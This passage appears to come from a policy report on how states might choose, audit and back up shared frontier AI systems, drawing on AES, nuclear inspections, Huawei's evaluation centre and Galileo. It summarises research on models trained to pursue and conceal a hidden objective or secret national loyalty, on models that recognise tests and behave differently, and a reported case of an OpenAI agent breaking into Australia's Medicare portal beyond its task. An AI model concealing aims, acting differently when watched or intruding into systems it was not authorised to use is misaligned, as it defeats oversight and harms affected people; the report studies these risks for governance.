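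Entering a competition for AI models would also be far more expensive than entering one for ciphers. A few academics could design a competitive cipher, and one of the 15 candidates came from a company in Costa Rica. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. An open call for frontier models would therefore probably attract several American entries, a few Chinese ones and little else, leaving most members to choose between other countries' models.

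Inviting public attacks on the entries is probably the part of the AES contest that would transfer best to AI models. Developers have a strong incentive to find faults in one another's models, and a competition could give each team access to its rivals' entries for several months. But some findings would be dangerous to publish. The bypass Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 led the US government to ban the model within days. Governments might also keep the worst flaws secret for later use, a problem NIST and the NSA never solved.

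The members could try to reproduce the main advantage of AES by requiring the winner to hand over its model's weights. Each member with enough chips could then keep running that version whatever the winner's government did. Developers would be reluctant to enter on those terms, since the weights are their most valuable asset, and the winner's government might forbid the transfer. Without this requirement, the members have influence only until they choose a winner, after which the winner's home state has as much control over the model as it would have had without a vote.

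### How scoring rules can pick the winner

NIST avoided numerical scores because the weights were open to argument. The organisers of an AI competition would find it harder to avoid scores, since rival governments are unlikely to accept one agency's overall judgement. But if a formula decided the winner, governments would argue over the weights before the competition instead. Suppose model A scores 90 for programming and 60 for its command of the members' languages, while model B scores 70 and 75. A wins only if programming counts for more than about 43% of the total. Governments that had tested both models beforehand would know which weight to demand.

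The testing conditions can matter even more. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model keeps in view. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. A rival that scored 80% with both harnesses would beat Astra by about 17 points if the competition used the standard harness, but lose by about 20 if it used the second.

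Both results are valid. The standard harness treats all models alike, and ARC Prize prefers it for comparisons. The other harness is arguably closer to what customers would get, since they can use OpenAI's software too. But if the winning model were going to run the public services of thirty countries, the choice of harness would matter more than most votes on the governing board, and a technical subcommittee unfamiliar to most ministers might make that choice.

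Tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, checks each answer automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and a report in The Decoder cover the results. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, which could easily exceed the gap between two leading models. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score might partly reflect memorization.

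The audit seems to have been useful, but the auditor was also a competitor, and a company has more reason to look for faults in tests that its own models fail. An international competition would need someone to write new problems and keep them secret from every entrant. Each member state could write some of the problems and seal them until the developers have submitted their models. The organisers could then leave out the problems a country wrote when scoring its model. Two allied governments could still share their problems with each other.

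### A contest model of the race to AGI

A competition would also change how developers behave before they submit anything. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses a mathematical model of contests to study a race between companies or governments to invent AGI. It does not discuss choosing a shared system, but a competition with one very valuable prize would create similar incentives.

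In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has some level of ability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most left over wins. If the leader has ability 0.9 and its rival 0.5, the leader can give up almost 0.4 and still be sure of winning. If the rival has 0.8, the leader can give up less than 0.1. Risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's abilities. Public rankings during a competition might therefore encourage developers to cut corners on safety by showing them how close their rivals are.

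In Naudé and Dimitri's own model, each team decides how much to spend. If team i spends x and its rival spends y, its chance of winning is

a·x / (b + x + y)

where a is the best chance the team could ever have and b measures how hard the research is. Everyone pays, including the losers. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting to lose money. It therefore keeps spending until its expected winnings only just cover its costs.

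For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, b is 20, and a is 0.8 for a strong team and 0.7 for a weaker one. The strong team can spend up to 60 without expecting a loss, and spending 60 gives it a 60% chance of success. If the weaker team then spent 10, its chance would be about 8% and its expected winnings about 8, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri's main result is that when the winner takes everything, only the team with the best combination of ability, cost and difficulty takes part, unless two teams are exactly tied.

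They find this somewhat reassuring, because fewer teams should mean less pressure to skimp on safety. But by the same reasoning, a careful team is at a severe disadvantage. Suppose careful work would raise the strong team's costs by 30%. The most it could spend would then buy only what 42 bought before, while a careless rival could still spend 50. The strong team would have to drop out, so the one team left racing may be there because it was willing to be less careful than the others.

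| Situation | Strong team's effort | Weaker team's effort | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Strong team seeks profit instead of the best chance | 9 | 41 | 51% |
| Strong team works carefully, weaker one does not | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Partial success is worth 50 | 70 | 0 | 62% |
| Heavy tax on careless work, light tax on careful work | 35 | 0 | 51% |

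The second row shows that the teams' aims also matter. A team that wants profit stops spending sooner, which makes it easier for a rival to compete. Governments competing over a strategic technology would probably behave more like the teams in the first row, and might even accept a financial loss.

Naudé and Dimitri suggest offering a second prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. The fourth row assumes that the strong team has at most a further 20% chance of building such a system. The second prize reduces the team's loss if it fails to reach AGI, so the team works harder, and AGI becomes slightly more likely. Naudé and Dimitri expect the extra investment to improve quality, but they acknowledge that it would also make public control more urgent. Their equations have no separate term for safety, so the model can't show that the extra money would go towards safety. Naudé's short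 World Economic Forum article, *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, claims that a second prize would make the competition less intense, but this doesn't follow from the model, in which total spending rises.

A tax related to safety looks more promising. Naudé and Dimitri propose a rate that is lower the "friendlier" the winning system is, and reaches 100% for the worst. In the last row, the tax is 50% for careless work and 10% for careful work. Careful work still costs 30% more, but the strong team now does better by being careful, and the weaker team still stays out. However, a government has to measure friendliness, which is much harder than measuring profit. The rival states would also have to agree on the rate, and none of them could easily collect the tax from a government that had just won.

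Their other main proposal is public procurement, in which governments pay for the research and write safety requirements into the contract. They suggest that a coalition such as the EU could do this, and concede that it would amount to nationalising AGI. Of their proposals, this is the closest to a competition for a shared model. Several states could pay three or four teams to develop candidates, which would keep weaker teams in the contest and let the states refuse a system that failed their tests. The states' leverage would depend on the developers needing the money. The leading team could ignore the contract if the best system would earn far more on the open market or give the team's home government a military advantage.

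### One winner, repeated contests or several models

NIST had to decide whether to choose one cipher or several. With several, users would have had a replacement if somebody broke one. But manufacturers said customers would expect every product to include all of them, which would raise costs. NIST chose one, named no reserve, and promised a review every five years. In its later contest for ciphers that resist quantum computers, it planned to approve several.

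A single AI model would be the cheapest to run and the easiest to inspect, but it would leave every member dependent on one supplier and one government. The defeated teams might lose their investors or their best researchers, so a member that regretted the choice could find after five years that no alternative was as good.

Holding the contest again every few years would give the winner a reason to treat its users well, if they could realistically switch to another system. The history of DES suggests that switching would be hard. NIST reviewed the cipher about every five years, and organisations that had already installed it tended to ask NIST to renew it. NIST did not withdraw it until 2005, seven years after the 56-hour attack. Replacing the AI system behind a country's hospitals and tax offices would probably be harder than replacing a cipher. By the second contest, the first winner's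 home state may also be strong enough to ignore the result.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | If one supplier's government cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent winner | Cheapest to run and inspect | Everyone loses the service |
| A new contest every few years | Supplier can lose its place | Everyone loses the service until a replacement is ready |
| Several models at once | Users can compare answers and switch | The other models can take over, if they are under different governments |

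Running several models side by side gives the best protection against a cut-off. It also makes bias easier to notice, since officials can put the same question to each model and investigate when one gives a different answer. However, models trained on similar data may share the same faults. To switch quickly, the members would have to keep spare computing power and use each model regularly, which would cost much more than having one.

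If the system combines the models' answers by weighted vote, a slightly better test score could give one model more than half the weight. That model would then decide every question, as Comsat could on ordinary matters at Intelsat. A 40% limit like Intelsat's later one would prevent this, but it should apply to each country's combined weight, because if three American models each held a third of the weight, a single order from the US government could remove all three.

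A country limit would force the members to use models from at least three countries. At present that would mean American models, Chinese models, and a third group much less capable than either. Many governments would refuse to use one of the first two for anything sensitive. They would then have to decide how much capability to give up for a supplier that neither the American nor the Chinese government could order to stop serving them.

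## Shared auditing by states that do not trust each other

A state that relies on another country's model could ask for the right to inspect it. Under shared auditing, inspectors from several states would follow common rules to examine one system together or to examine each other's systems. Auditors could tell the other members if the controlling state broke a promise, ideally while those members still had time to withhold chips, move to another model or form a coalition. They could not force the controlling state to keep its promises.

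### What auditors would have to establish

A hidden loyalty is the hardest thing to rule out. Suppose auditors put 10,000 questions to a model, chosen at random from real use, and find no sign that it favours its home country. They can then be about 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 requests. A government that sends it a million requests a day could still be getting up to 300 biased answers daily. A loyalty that affected the model's answers only during a war would probably not appear in a peacetime sample.

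Auditors also have to know that the model in service is the one they inspected. Two states can easily check that their copies of the weights match by comparing hashes, without exchanging the weights. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. But auditors would still need to know which file the machines have loaded and, because the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions, what other software surrounds it. They would have to check again after every update.

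Finally, members may have agreed to limits on use, such as not using the system to plan cyberattacks on another member, or not training a successor before a certain date. Evidence of compliance is in the usage logs and data centre activity. But logs that would reveal planning for a forbidden attack would also reveal what each member's foreign ministry had asked the system.

### What an inspection gives away

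*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that many agreements are never made because an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also show the other side where to strike. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both states. The Soviet Union faced this problem with Baruch's proposed survey in 1946. Iraq had a similar complaint in the 1990s, when UN inspectors were searching it for banned weapons. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications.

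An AI audit could reveal the model's weights, training methods or weaknesses. An auditor who learned how to bypass a shared model's safeguards could use that knowledge against everyone who relies on the model. AI companies were also poor at keeping secrets even without foreign inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but stopping a determined state requires a higher level.

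*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would largely keep foreign inspectors away from companies. An international organisation would certify countries, and each country's own regulator would deal with its companies. Members would refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A member that did not enforce these bans could lose its own certificate, which would give each government a reason to enforce them. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to obtain leading laboratories' technology, and their design gives states less opportunity to do so.

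This suits the countries with the laboratories. A country that only uses the system would have to rely on the regulator of the state it is worried about. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department both approved Fable 5 as safe and decided which foreigners could have it. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, which a dependent state might most want to inspect.

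### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a uranium enrichment programme that no international inspector could visit, and neither had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were long-standing rivals, both recently under military rule. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations, so they know what the plants they visit should look like.

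The two governments had opened up gradually. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant shortly before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. In 1987 and 1988 the two presidents toured each other's enrichment sites. When inspectors started work, neither side had to reveal much at once, and neither was giving up a bomb that the other lacked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) joined through a four-way agreement that took effect in 1994, and it draws its own conclusions.

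ABACC has also had to deal with secrets. In 2004, Brazil refused to remove panels around the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant when the IAEA came to inspect it. Brazil said it was protecting its own technology, but some outside analysts suspected it wanted to hide a resemblance to Urenco's designs. A compromise later that year let inspectors see the pipes and valves connected to the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves.

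This was tolerable because inspectors can learn a lot from what enters and leaves a plant. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which at 0.7% contains 7 kg of uranium-235. If 100 kg comes out as fuel at 4%, that accounts for 4 kg, and the remaining 900 kg of waste should contain the other 3 kg. If the waste contains much less, inspectors know that some enriched uranium is missing, even without seeing behind the panels. They also use cameras and seals, and take wipe samples because making bomb-grade uranium leaves traces in the plant.

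Inspectors have no similar quantity to balance when checking a model's loyalty. The closest equivalent in AI is computing time. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has and how many hours they ran can work out whether there was enough spare computing time for an undeclared training run. That would help to enforce a ban on large runs, but it would not show what the permitted runs had trained into the model.

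ABACC also depended on a reciprocity that a shared AI system would usually lack. If Argentina or Brazil obstructed an inspection, the other could obstruct the next one. The Netherlands or New Zealand would have no frontier model for Americans to inspect, so they would need another way to retaliate. The United States and China are closer to the ABACC case, since each has laboratories and secrets that the other would like to see.

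### Britain's centre for checking Huawei's equipment

British telephone companies began buying network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, in the 2000s. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance could search the source code of its products for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff. From 2014 a British official chaired a board that oversaw their work and published a report every year.

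The auditors had better access than most customers get. Even so, in 2018 and again in 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. Huawei's engineering was careless. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security program, in four different versions, some of them old. The board did not think the Chinese state was behind the defects. But in software with so many accidental flaws, auditors would struggle to recognise a deliberate one.

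They also had trouble matching the code they had read to the software in British networks. A compiler turns source code into the form that machines run, and unless engineers control every step, the same source can produce different files. By early 2019, after a lot of work by both sides, the centre could reproduce the released version of just one product, and no British operator had yet installed it. For every other product, the auditors could not be sure they had read the code used to build the released software.

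Auditors can check that a data centre is running the AI model they tested more easily than they can with ordinary software, because they test the same kind of file that the data centre runs and can compare the hashes. Checking how the model was made is harder. The equivalent of the source code is the training data and the training program. To confirm that these produced the weights, auditors would have to repeat the training, which would be very expensive for a frontier model and would not give exactly the same result.

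Ten years of auditing gave Britain a fairly accurate picture of Huawei's software, but the arrangement ended largely because of restrictions imposed by a third country, the United States. In January 2020 the British government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer part of the 5G network and kept it out of the core. That May the United States restricted Huawei's use of chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar parts, whose risks they could not manage. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The US government and many members of parliament had also been pressing for a ban.

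### Searching a model for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a secret aim in a model. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the five it had not been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

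Four teams had three days to find the model's aim, which they had not been told. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a tool that sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, failed to find the aim.

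That result is useful to a state negotiating an inspection right, but it comes from four teams and one model, and the teams presumably expected to find something. The game included no innocent models, so it didn't measure how often auditors would accuse an honest developer, which matters as well as how often they miss a hidden loyalty. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a shared model has a hidden loyalty, and that auditors catch such a loyalty 75% of the time but wrongly flag 10% of honest models.

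| Auditors' success rate | Suspicion after a clean audit | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 65% |
| 25% | 17% | 38% |

A clean result would lower the suspicion from 20% to about 6% if the auditors had good access, but would hardly change it if their access was poor. Even with good access, about a third of the alarms would be false, and a government might respond to a false alarm by cutting off a system or threatening another state.

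Later work has tried to automate the search. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the planted aim in the same model 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many parallel searches raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), is a larger test with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Direct questioning does not reveal the behaviour in any of them. The AI agent did best with tools that generate many varied questions, and tools for looking inside the model helped less. This somewhat weakens the case for insisting on access to the weights, although human teams might use the same tools better. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers planted the behaviour, so a high score against one kind of hidden loyalty may not carry over to another. A government that wanted a loyal model could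 also put much more work into making one than these researchers did.

### Models that recognise tests

An audit is less informative if the model behaves well because it has noticed the audit. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. That autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of the company's automated audits of the model. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model behaved worse in some cases.

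By early 2026, models' recognition that they might be in a test had begun to limit what outside auditors could conclude. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo found nothing seriously wrong, but the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not consider the results good evidence either way without many more experiments.

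This is another reason for shared audits to examine records of real use and the inside of the model, as well as its answers to test questions. A controlling state will be most reluctant to give access to those records and to the inside of the model.

### What national institutes have tested together

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and some already work together. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies chose to give the institutes access, and the two governments are close allies.

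An international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, not including China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In the next, a larger group tested a French model and one of Google's in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Anyone could download the weights of all three models, so the testers did not need access to anything secret. The exercises mainly aimed to learn why different laboratories got different results from the same test. States would need to understand this before one accused another based on a test score.

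A government can also audit a rival's published model without the rival's permission. In September 2025 the American institute reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. A shared audit should look for this kind of bias. But American officials chose the questions, the comparison models and the definition of a misleading narrative. If the Chinese government thought the result unfair, it had little reason to accept it. It might have had more reason if its own experts had helped write the test.

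### Tools for checking without seeing everything

Several proposals would let auditors confirm a particular fact while learning little else. Belfield describes one from the researcher Yonadav Shavit for finding undeclared training runs. The auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not return a solution in time may be doing undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. If 5% of a data centre's chips are working on a secret run and each of these would miss its deadline, an auditor who tests 100 chips has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are involved, the chance is 63%, and the auditor would need to test about 300 chips to reach 95%.

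Shavit has also proposed signed records of training. A developer would save the weights at intervals, record a hash of each saved copy, and list the data used in between. Inspectors would later pick a few intervals at random and repeat only those steps instead of the whole run. If the recorded data turns one copy into the next, the record is probably genuine. Chips round numbers slightly differently between runs, so the inspectors have to allow small differences without missing a real change. Researchers have tried versions of this on small models. A genuine record would not prove that the model was loyal, because somebody would still have to read the data and look for anything suspicious.

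The inspectors would also see the data and the training program, which is a good reason to repeat the steps in a secure facility that both sides run. The host would bring in the weights and records, the auditors would bring their tests, and only the agreed results would leave the building. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on the similar problem of letting inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons confirm that a container held a warhead without learning how to build one. They designed a radiation detector that shows only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust such a device, so the partners can build several identical ones and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart. Making and checking duplicates is much easier with a simple detector than with a rack of AI chips.

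Other checks rely on the chips. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret number built in by the manufacturer. Apple uses something like this for its AI service. An iPhone sends a request to a server only if the server proves that it is running software Apple has published for outside inspection. As with the encrypted processors in the Intelsat-style plan, other governments would have to trust the manufacturer.

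| Tool | What auditors could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | In everyday use |
| Signed statement from a chip | Which software a machine has loaded | On sale, but untested against a government that owns the building |
| Puzzles for random chips | Whether a chip is busy | Proposed |
| Signed training records | Declared data produced these weights | Tried on small models |
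| Jointly run secure facility | Agreed test results, without releasing the weights | Never built by rival states for AI |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reaches a similar judgement. It argues that states could eventually check one another's large data centres through several independent methods, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. But it says that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested by anyone seriously trying to defeat them. This work may take years, during which developers can update a model many times.

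Belfield is more hopeful about the number of places to watch. Only five to ten companies can afford frontier training, and one to three firms handle many of the steps in making advanced chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive item in the nuclear trade. He would start with audits by national regulators and later have an international agency check them. He acknowledges that this depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous data centres.

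### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another institution, the agent made the portal carry out its instructions. It then read both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

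Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
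| 11 September | Staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

Australia got its first notice 83 days after the break-in and about a month after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the last month to "validating and investigating the facts". Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reported that during that month, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach. Prime minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the choice of mailbox unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

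Australia caused some of the delay. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and the warning took nine days to get from its inbox to the prime minister's office. An incident channel between governments needs someone at the receiving end who reads messages at night and knows whom to call.

The case also suggests that audits should cover internal models as well as public ones. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an inspection of the public models would have missed it. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. Outside auditors would have needed the company's internal records to do the same, and a state that merely buys a service has no obvious right to them.

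### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies had begun to promise more outside scrutiny two weeks before Albanese's announcement became a diplomatic matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working there daily with access to internal tests might well have found the Medicare breach sooner.

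How much this would help a foreign government depends on who employs the evaluators and whom they may tell. If an evaluator had found the breach in July but owed the company confidentiality, Australia would have been no better off. A state that depends on the company would want to nominate some of the evaluators, or at least have them report serious incidents to every affected government. The company's home government might object to foreign nominees for the same reason it screens foreign investors.

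On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be weaker than the one for Huawei in Britain, where the company also paid but British officials vetted the staff and ran the oversight board.

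### The US–China dialogue by December 2026

The United States and China have tried to talk about AI risks before. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

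Talks resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations. Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

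The results by early December were modest. In a speech before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor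 it. There seems to be no public record of a separate November session of the dialogue.

The incident channel is the most concrete part, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent accessing websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, so each first needs rules requiring its own companies to report them.

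A warning channel requires much less of the two governments than an inspection would. Each decides what to report, and the other cannot check for omissions. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

Argentina and Brazil began their nuclear cooperation by warning each other before public announcements and arranging visits for their presidents, several years before any inspector counted uranium. American and Chinese institutes could take a similar step by jointly testing models that both countries have already published, which would expose no secret weights. The tests would not reveal what either country was training in private, but they would give specialists from both countries some practice in agreeing on what a test result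 means.

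## Galileo and the middle-power plan to build a second system

A country that learns from an audit that its supplier has broken a promise still needs an alternative, and one option is to build a second system. Europe did this in satellite navigation. It already had free use of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), but the US military ran it and could degrade the signal, so Europe built Galileo. In November 2025 a group of researchers proposed that middle powers do something similar for AI. A second system protects its owners without relying on a stronger state's promises, but it is expensive, and its owners have to agree on who controls it.

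### How the US military ran GPS

The US Department of Defense started GPS in 1973 and had it fully working by 1995, at a cost of about $14 billion, according to *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003). A receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from four satellites. Anyone can use the civilian signal for free, while American and allied forces have an encrypted signal that is more accurate and harder to jam.

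Until 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times and orbits, which typically put civilian users' positions off by about 100 metres. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that this would end at midnight on 1 May. He had promised in 1996, before Europe proposed Galileo, to stop within ten years, so competition from Galileo probably had little influence on the decision.

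Users abroad still had only a president's promise that the errors would not come back. In September 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that caused them, as the official page *Selective Availability* explains. This made the promise easier to believe, because the government was giving up the equipment it would need to break it. But American forces kept their plan to be able to jam the civilian signal over a battlefield.

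### Why Europe wanted its own system

Lindström and Gasparini cite an estimate that losing GPS would cost European economies €130–500 million a day. They thought a deliberate shutdown unlikely, since it would hurt the American economy too. They also expected improvements to GPS and its Russian counterpart, GLONASS, to meet Europe's civilian needs. The better arguments for Galileo were industrial and political.

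In a note reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the European Commission warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. It also complained that an American company would not sell the processors that decode secure signals separately, only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned of "vassal status", according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

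In March 2002 European transport ministers approved €450 million to start developing Galileo. Estimates at the time put deployment at €3.2–3.6 billion and the total, including twelve years of operation, at about €6 billion. Service was due to begin in 2008 but began in December 2016, and by 2018 Galileo had become a €10 billion programme.

### The dispute over overlapping signals

Galileo would include an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), which would keep working in a crisis. The Commission wanted to broadcast it on frequencies that the United States planned to use for M-code, a new military GPS signal. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, objected in a letter to several European defence ministers. He said the overlap would make it much harder to keep GPS working in a war while denying satellite navigation to an enemy, according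 to the letter as quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). If an enemy got hold of PRS receivers, American forces could not jam them without also jamming their own receivers.

The Commission replied that the frequencies belonged to no single country, that European engineers could prevent interference, and that only approved users would get receivers. It suggested that the United States mainly wanted to protect its "world monopoly" on secure navigation.

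Both sides wanted a secure signal that the other could not switch off. Lindström and Gasparini report that the main alternative to the overlap would have let the United States jam the PRS on its own, which Europe wanted to prevent. With an overlap, each side could jam the other's secure signal only by jamming its own. That guarantee would have been strong because it did not depend on goodwill, but it would also have protected an enemy with a stolen receiver.

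Wolfowitz had recommended that Europe not deploy Galileo. Once Europe was clearly going ahead, the United States accepted the system on condition that its signals did not interfere with GPS. The two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Europe moved the PRS away from the M-code, so each side could jam the other's secure signal without losing its own. The agreement also covers trade, requiring each side to consult the other before introducing rules that would effectively force people to use a particular civilian system, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*. The agreement formally entered into force only in December 2011, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2004).

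Europe therefore got its own system, but one that the United States could jam. It reached this settlement eighteen months before the first Galileo test satellite flew. A funded plan for a rival system seems to have changed the American position well before the system existed.

### China's investment and Britain's exclusion

China pledged €200 million to Galileo in October 2003, according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher*. SpaceNews reported that China would spend almost all of the money at home, on ground installations and its own navigation industry. China agreed to pay only €5 million in cash for a place in Galileo's management. The agreement, whose text appeared in Times Higher Education, left the Public Regulated Service (PRS), the security features and the critical controls to a separate deal. Europe then kept the PRS closed to governments outside Europe.

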